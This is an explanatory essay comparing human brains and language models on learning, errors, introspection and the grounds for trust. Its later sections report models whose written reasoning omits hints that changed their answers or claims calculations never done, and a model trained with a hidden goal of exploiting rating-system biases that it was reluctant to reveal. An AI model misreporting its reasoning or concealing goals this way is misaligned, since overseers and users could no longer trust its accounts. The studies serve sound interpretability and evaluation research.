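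Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, looked for learning signals specific to individual neurons. They trained mice to control the activity of two groups of four or five neurons through an interface that linked this activity to a reward. The two groups were mixed in the same patch of cortex, and the researchers decided how each affected the reward. A chemical signal that reached the whole patch equally couldn't make the two groups change differently. The researchers report that the dendrites carry signals specific to the neuron, which counts against the view that the cortex has only global signals to learn from. The result doesn't favor backpropagation over most other successful learning methods, because those also need instructions for individual units.

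If brains turn out to use nothing like backpropagation, they would differ from language models in how they are trained, but not necessarily in what the training produces. In the small example, backpropagation ended with weights of 0.94 and 2.14, and feedback alignment ended with about −2.19 and −0.91, but both networks double their input by multiplying twice.

### Learning throughout life

*The brain as a blueprint* also says that brains are unlikely to share the separation of training from use. Developers could let a model's weights keep changing during use, as a person's synapses do, but new training tends to damage old knowledge. Take a unit that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has been trained to output 2 when both inputs are 1, with both weights at 1. Suppose it is then trained only on a new case, where the inputs are 1 and 0 and the output should be 0. Gradient descent lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves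 w₂ alone. The new output is right, but the output for the old case has dropped from 2 to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would have satisfied both cases, and training would have found them if the old example had stayed in the data. For a language model, keeping old examples in the data means mixing old material into every update and then testing the model again. Brains mostly avoid the problem, possibly in part because they consolidate memories during sleep.

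Current systems work around fixed weights in several ways. The model receives the whole conversation again at every step, so it can use a fact from the first message in its fiftieth reply. Some programs let a model save notes to a file and read them in a later session, or search documents that are newer than its training data. Developers also train and release new versions, but this is the only one of these methods that changes the weights. A model that relies on the others is somewhat like a patient who can't form new long-term memories and keeps a diary. He can look up what happened yesterday, but reading the diary won't improve his violin playing.

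This difference in procedure matters a lot for claims about how the two systems learn from experience, but it hardly affects claims about what happens while a model reads a single sentence. It also does little to support the denial argument, since developers freeze weights for practical reasons and could choose not to, though this would have drawbacks.

### Easy tasks that models still fail

People and models can also be compared by what they get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what color the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The questions come in families of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The average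 for those five fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, because four independent answers that are each right 97 percent of the time will all be right only 89 percent of the time. People make slips too. Kelly and colleagues also kept only seed questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. This selection makes the models look worse, just as a test made only of optical illusions would make people look bad. The results therefore show that gaps exist, but they are weaker evidence of how common the gaps are in ordinary use.

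The kind of mistake is more revealing than the number. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. Other tests of vision show a wider gap:

- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 problems that require looking around a picture, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent, and none of the six solved a single tangle. Newer models have come out since July, when the test appeared.
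- Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a library shelf with gaps and asks whether two more books would fit. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered no, three times out of three. Elorian picked such examples to illustrate its test, so they aren't a fair sample of what these models can see.

A system with few internal loops should struggle with these tasks. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares human reaction times with the accuracy of models that take both images and text, on tasks such as counting objects and comparing rotated shapes, and traces the divergence to the models' weakness at processing images step by step. A rival explanation is that a model may lose fine detail when it converts a picture into activations, and looping could not restore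 that detail.

A consistent difference in answers is stronger evidence about how two systems work than a similarity is. Two systems that give the same answers may use different procedures, like the two XOR networks. If they reliably give different answers to the same question, they must process the picture differently, even if the only difference is the equivalent of bad eyesight. On tasks like these, the likeness argument is wrong. But the failures vary by model. Among 12 of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested, consistency scores ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent, so the results don't support the idea that networks in general can't do what people do.

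### Mistakes that people and models share

People and models make similar mistakes on some reasoning tasks. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied errors on ARC puzzles in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers started with a short program that solved the puzzle correctly. An AI then proposed small edits to the program, and the researchers kept those that exactly reproduced a person's or model's wrong answer.

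This worked for 49 percent of the human errors they studied and for 52 to 63 percent of the errors from two language models, one of them run at three levels of reasoning effort. In one puzzle, the rule is to paint the least common shape red and the others blue. People often mistakenly painted the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Using the wrong feature was the most common type of error in both people and models, and the programs behind the errors tended to be simpler than the correct ones.

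LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 when the machine errors came from model settings that were less accurate than people. For the more accurate settings they scored only 0.57 to 0.63, which wasn't reliably better than guessing. However, people and models differed in which puzzles they failed. Their success rates correlated at 0.30 to 0.34, while those of the different model settings correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82. The programs also describe only the rule that a solver ended up with, not how the solver reached it.

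People and language models also make similar errors in everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, so the correct answer is that it gets colder. Both people and models often got this wrong, although they did well when the soup was on the stove. People were right 71 percent of the time overall. The types of question that were hard for people were also hard for gemma-4-12b, the model that resembled them most, with a correlation of 0.89. People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again, so inattention doesn't explain the human errors.

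Studdiford and Lupyan then altered units inside the models. Some units were sensitive to the abstract structure of a scenario, and others to its particular content, such as whether it mentioned a city or a painting. The content-sensitive units were mainly responsible for the match with people. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people also rely heavily on pattern matching. The experiment is good evidence about the models, but the conclusion about people is an inference, because nobody could make the same alteration in them.

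People and language models also both spend more effort on harder problems. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning* (2025) asked people and six models to choose between cases for content moderation. When both cases contained the same slur, people took 31 percent longer and the models wrote 51 to 306 percent more reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) also reports a match between people's response times and the number of tokens models use, after allowing for question length. Almost any system that can spend more effort on harder problems would show this pattern, so it is little evidence of how people or models reach their answers.

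The shared errors are better evidence than that, but copying could also explain them. Developers train language models to predict what people write, so a good model should reproduce many human mistakes whatever its inner workings. The ARC errors are harder to explain by copying, because people seldom write out their wrong answers to colored-grid puzzles. Those errors might instead come from the puzzles themselves, since any solver that stops searching too early will tend to settle on a rule that is too simple.

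### Whether better models become more like brains

Neural networks don't always become more like brains as they improve, as they would if there were only one good way to see or to understand language. Linsley and colleagues describe how, for about a decade, networks that recognized objects more accurately also better predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognizing objects. The trend then reversed, and networks more accurate than about 70 percent on ImageNet matched the neurons less well. Networks near that level matched best, accounting for about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperforms people on one version of ImageNet, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

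Linsley and colleagues think the newer networks have learned to use different features of the pictures than people do. They had people mark the parts of an image that mattered for recognizing an object, and compared these with the parts that influenced each network. Here too the match improved up to a point and then worsened. Some accurate networks relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that both vision and language models keep getting better at predicting human brain activity as their performance rises. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from a score of 20 to 40 helps about as much as going from 10 to 20. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) finds that vision models that matched human brain scans better also resembled each other more and performed better on new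 images.

Part of the conflict may come from how researchers summarize the data. Suppose four networks have accuracies of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent and brain scores of 20, 40, 50 and 45. The correlation is 0.83, even though the most accurate network matches the brain less well than the second most accurate. The studies also differ in what they measured, since one recorded single neurons in one region of a monkey's brain and the others used human scans. But *Alignment between Brains and AI* reports that the match keeps rising as models approach the top of their benchmarks, so differences in how the data are summarized can't explain the whole conflict.

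Comparisons of behavior also give mixed results. On ARC, the more accurate models made errors that were harder to tell from people's. In the everyday scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 87 percent, but both matched people less well than weaker models did. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because a system that is right 90 percent of the time can agree with a person who is right 71 percent of the time on at most 81 percent of questions with two possible answers.

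A more capable model isn't necessarily more like the brain, so researchers who want a model of the brain may have to train for that likeness directly. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. The networks' decisions then became more like people's, and the networks better predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys, even though they weren't trained on brain recordings.

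## What people and models say about their own reasons

Altman defended the release of models that nobody fully understands by pointing out that people can ask a person why he thinks something without looking at his neurons. This parity argument assumes that people's answers are mostly right and that language models' answers are about as good, but it doesn't require the models to resemble brains.

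### Stockings, detergents and hidden influences

The best-known challenge to the first assumption is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

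In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorizing related pairs raised the share who gave the expected answer, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent on average across eight questions. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide."

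People also reported being influenced by things that had no detectable effect. A group of 152 students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

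Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their behavior may be judging which causes are plausible, much as an outsider would, without consulting any memory of what went on in their minds. On this theory, their explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Someone who turned down a job because it paid half her current salary will probably say so. She is less likely to mention that the interview was just before lunch, even if that mattered too.

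Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the experiments don't measure how often everyday explanations are wrong. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. The results also concern groups, so they don't show whether a particular student's explanation was wrong. If 20 of every 100 students with a relevant word pair gave the expected word, about 10 of them would have given it without the pair, so a student who said she named Tide because her mother uses it may have been right.

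*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the fabrics and picked the one that felt smoothest, without knowing why it felt smoothest. This is a fair defense of introspection, but it doesn't help the parity argument much, because a job applicant who asks whether her name counted against her is asking about a cause of the decision.

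### Defending a choice one didn't make

Choice blindness experiments avoid the problem with groups because the experimenter knows what each person chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but three times per person he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

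People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps immediately, or 13 percent. Including swaps they mentioned in a later interview, they noticed at most 26 percent. Independent raters found the reasons people gave for the swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some people praised features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blond woman. A few gave a reason that fitted their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn face.

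But a person who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version in which 41 people chose between color photographs and the researchers swapped eight of the choices. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps as they happened. After the researchers told them about the swaps, participants picked out 84 percent from a sheet of all the pairs, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures they hadn't mentioned, as pupils do when people are surprised.

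Ten of the 41 participants never reported a swap during the experiment. Nine of these said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. They knew what they had chosen and were going along with the experimenter. The design made swaps easier to notice because it used no card trick and showed each picture for five seconds. The result therefore doesn't prove that most people in the 2005 experiment noticed too.

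Memory studies also suggest that people still remember their original choice. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic faces looked on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. People missed nearly 41 percent of the changes. When later asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered number in only 3 percent of cases.

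Choice blindness is good evidence that people can produce convincing reasons on demand for choices they didn't make, but it is weaker evidence of ignorance about oneself than its name suggests. The convincing reasons are the more important problem for someone deciding whether to trust an explanation, because the raters couldn't tell them from genuine ones by their tone or detail.

### Cases in which people get it right

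People do much better when they report on considerations they deliberately weighed. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A simple model of such a choice gives each option a value:

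value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ to x₉ are the option's scores on the attributes, and each w is how much the person cares about that attribute. A unit in a neural network computes the same kind of weighted sum. The researchers estimated each person's weights from their choices, allowing for shortcuts such as considering only one attribute. They then compared these estimates with the weights people said they had used.

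The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes, and senior faculty had predicted 0.32. About half the people in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when the researchers excluded those people.

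The study also tested whether people were just making good guesses about themselves. Other participants saw all of one person's choices and tried to work out the weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy. Their correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. The choosers therefore knew something that their choices didn't reveal, which Nisbett and Wilson's theory doesn't predict.

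Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported whether they had used each shortcut, compared with 17 percent by chance. The researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and later gave them a list of the attributes to rate. Nobody tested whether they would have noticed a preference for the option on the right.

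The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because people often know which reasons they weighed but are bad at detecting influences they never thought of as reasons.

### What models write about their reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, but when researchers asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the 1. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing sums. If so, its explanation came from a common theory of how addition works. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people's explanations of their own behavior also come from common theories. The parallel isn't exact, because someone who adds on paper can usually describe the steps correctly.

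Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's researchers found that this reasoning matched Claude's internal steps in some cases but not in others. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When the researchers suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backward from it to find steps that led to it.

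To measure how common such omissions are, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint about the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) did this with open-weight reasoning models and used Claude Sonnet to judge their reasoning. The average acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.8 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also differed widely between types of hint.

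| Type of hint | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure to agree with someone | 62.1% | 45.6% |
| Pressure to be consistent | 31.0% | 16.7% |
| Metadata | 70.9% | 85.0% |
| Information tied to grading | 81.3% | 96.0% |
| Information from an unethical source | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| Average | 66.6% | 65.1% |

Across all models, the reasoning acknowledged consistency pressure only 34.2 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* suggests that models mention grading and unethical hints more often because these are explicit and hard to explain away. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people report noticeable, plausible causes better than subtle ones.

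Nisbett and Wilson describe a human version of the experiment, in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to bring together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. After several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds of this hint, people typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Slightly less than a third mentioned the hint, even when Maier kept asking how they had solved the problem. If he had first shown them a useless hint, they credited that one and denied that the real one had helped.

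The two kinds of experiment are too different to compare their percentages directly, but they give no reason to think that models are worse than people at reporting hints. They are the best evidence so far for the parity argument. They also show that a model's written reasoning, like a person's account, can leave out the influence an investigator most wants to find.

### Whether models can observe themselves

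A model could explain itself more reliably if it could detect its own internal states. In experiments first reported in 2025, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by concept injection. Researchers find a pattern of activations v that stands for a concept, then add it to the model's activations a during an unrelated conversation:

new activations = a + c · v

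where c sets the strength. They then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. In some trials it names the concept. After an injection of the pattern for text in capital letters, for example, one answer mentioned an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

Lindsey counts a model's answer about its internal state as introspection only if the answer is accurate, if changes in the state change the answer, and if the model doesn't infer the state from its earlier output. The answer must also come from a representation of the state, rather than translate the state directly into words. Researchers find this last condition the hardest to test.

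The injection might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, in which case the model would correctly report an injection without having detected anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a replication in which the balance between "yes" and "no" depended largely on the prompt's wording. It also reports that models can detect that something is wrong but often make up what it is.

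*Latent Introspection* (2026) used a stricter design. It injected a concept into the model during the first turn of a conversation with fixed text, then stopped the injection before asking about the concept. The transcript was the same with or without the injection, so its words could not reveal the concept. The model's later answers, or its activations, still carried information about which concept had been injected, and that information must have come from the model's stored internal states. *Latent Introspection* leaves open the possibility that the concept simply persisted and later processing read it. An answer can depend on an internal state in this way without the model observing that state.

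*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed the hidden states at one position in a text and asked the model to report where the change was, or that there was none. It found that one set of internal components affects whether the model reports a change and another affects which position it reports. This makes it unlikely that the results came from a bias toward answering "yes" that happened to be right.

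The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results from more natural tests. One experiment suggested that a model has information about itself that another model can't get from the same record of its behavior. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. This test resembles the comparison with observers in the study of homes and movies, but here the model had no advantage over an outsider.

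Some models can report some of their internal states, at least when researchers put those states there. Nobody has shown that a chatbot uses this ability when a user asks why it recommended one medicine over another.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics overestimate how transparent people are, and so hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. People justify their actions by citing beliefs and goals, and Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms' decisions should be justified the same way, rather than by describing the algorithms' "architectural innards". They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining what a system does by treating it as having beliefs and goals.

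Nisbett and Wilson's experiments support part of the argument, but the later work on homes and movies shows that people are less opaque than it suggests. The experiments on models also reveal a problem with the proposed remedy, because a model's written reasoning already explains its answer in terms of beliefs and goals, yet often leaves out what changed the answer. Researchers had to compare runs with and without the hint to discover this.

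In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants for the sake of argument that AI is at least as transparent as people, but denies that this makes AI acceptable. He argues that the hidden processes in people are much the same from one person to the next, change slowly, and have a long history that others have observed. AI systems vary widely and change fast, so their hidden processes may contain something new, such as a form of discrimination that nobody knows to look for. Hill says that if some humans were as varied and unfamiliar as AI, we shouldn't trust them with our decisions either.

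The results of *Lie to Me* fit Hill's description. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4 percent of the grading hints that influenced it but only 24.2 percent of those that invited it to agree with someone. A user therefore can't infer much about how candid a model will be about one influence from its candor about another, or from another model's candor. But individual people's self-knowledge also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance in the study of homes and movies, so it is less uniform than it would have to be for Hill's argument to hold.

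Other defenders of a double standard point to malfunctions. If a machine fails because of a technical detail, its goals and beliefs won't explain the failure, and someone has to examine the design. For example, researchers examined the activations of the model that ranked 9.11 above 9.9 and found the cause there. But doctors examine people in the same way. If they suspect a stroke, they order a brain scan and don't rely on the reasons the patient gives. Privacy is a better reason to treat people and models differently, since a person has a right not to have her brain examined, and a company has a much weaker claim to keep a model's workings secret.

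Another reply is that giving a reason changes what a person does next. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has made a commitment. If she hires someone with even less experience the next day, colleagues will ask her to explain, so she has a motive to act on her stated reason from then on. Common explanation tools for algorithms fit a simpler model to the algorithm's inputs and outputs, and the explanations they produce don't change what the algorithm does. If such a tool attributes a program's crime predictions to age when the program really relies on ethnicity, the program keeps using ethnicity until a programmer finds the error.

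Choice blindness research supports the claim that the reasons people give can affect their later choices. In follow-up experiments, people who had been tricked into defending a face they hadn't chosen tended to pick it when they chose again between the same faces. In a study of political opinions, false feedback about people's own answers still affected their attitudes a week later, especially if they had given reasons. Acting on stated reasons makes people more predictable, but it can also commit them to a reason that played no part in their original choice. It probably doesn't remove influences they haven't noticed. A shopper who says she chose stockings for their fabric may try to judge by fabric next time and still prefer the pair on the right because of its position.

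The contrast between people and AI is also less sharp for language models than for separate explanation tools. When a model writes a reason, that text becomes part of its input and can affect everything it writes later in the conversation. But the model's weights don't change, so in a new conversation it has no record of the reason it gave unless it is given a saved note.

### What else trust rests on

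People seldom trust a stranger's explanation on its own. A patient trusts a surgeon partly because the surgeon is human, the hospital has seen her results and she could lose her license. Some of these reasons also apply to language models, along with others that don't apply to people.

| Ground for trust | A person | A language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Built like those who trust it | Yes | No |
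| Long experience with its kind | Yes, over many generations | A few years, with frequent new versions |
| A track record of its own | Often, especially in a profession | Yes, if someone has collected it for that version |
| Liability | Can lose money, a job or liberty | Can't, although its developer or operator may have to pay |
| The same test many times over | No, because people remember | Yes |
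| Inspection and alteration of its inner parts | Very limited | Yes, for anyone with the weights |

The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports the view that a good track record should ease concerns about an algorithm just as it does about a person. Its writer adds that claims of an algorithm's superior accuracy still need clear evidence in areas such as hiring, health care and punishment. Muralidharan and Savulescu also argue that opening an algorithm's inner workings to scrutiny isn't the best way to make AI trustworthy or to let people challenge its decisions.

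The strength of a record depends on how many cases it covers. If a system has an independent probability p of failing in each case, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.001 and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5 percent. So a surgeon or a model with 3,000 cases and no serious failure probably fails less than once in a thousand. That may be good enough for one surgeon, but a model with the same record that handles a million cases a day could still fail a thousand times daily. Copies of the model may also fail on the same kinds of cases because they have the same weights, whereas a thousand surgeons are unlikely to share a blind spot.

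The calculation also assumes that the tested cases resemble later ones. That assumption may fail if a model can distinguish tests from real use, and a new version needs new tests.

Repeatable tests partly make up for this. An investigator can give a model the same job application in two separate conversations, changing only the name. If she repeats this often enough to allow for random variation, she can learn whether the name affected the decision on that application, without relying on the model's explanation. She couldn't run this test on a human recruiter, because she couldn't make him forget the first application. For the same reason, Nisbett and Wilson could find the effect of position on shoppers' choice of stockings only by comparing groups.

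Examining a model's activations helps when its own account is unreliable. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the systems that rated its answers. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but researchers found features for it in the activations. Because Anthropic had planted the goal, the result shows that the method can work, but not how often it would find a goal that nobody suspected.

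### How much of the parity argument stands

People reasonably trust each other without a neuron-by-neuron explanation, so the lack of one for a model isn't enough to rule out trust. Altman's argument that we can ask for reasons is much weaker, because both people and models leave out important influences when they explain themselves. With people, other grounds for trust make up for some of these omissions. Models lack several of those grounds, so trusting them as much requires more evidence from tests and inspection. The same standard applies to people, since trusting an unfamiliar kind of person with no record and nothing to lose would also require that evidence.

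The amount of evidence needed to trust a model depends on the task. A company could let a model sort invoices after checking its work on a few thousand of them, without knowing how it sorts them. For a task where one failure could be catastrophic, no feasible number of successful tests may be enough, and the model's assurance that it has good reasons adds very little evidence. In that case, not knowing how the model works is a good reason to withhold trust.
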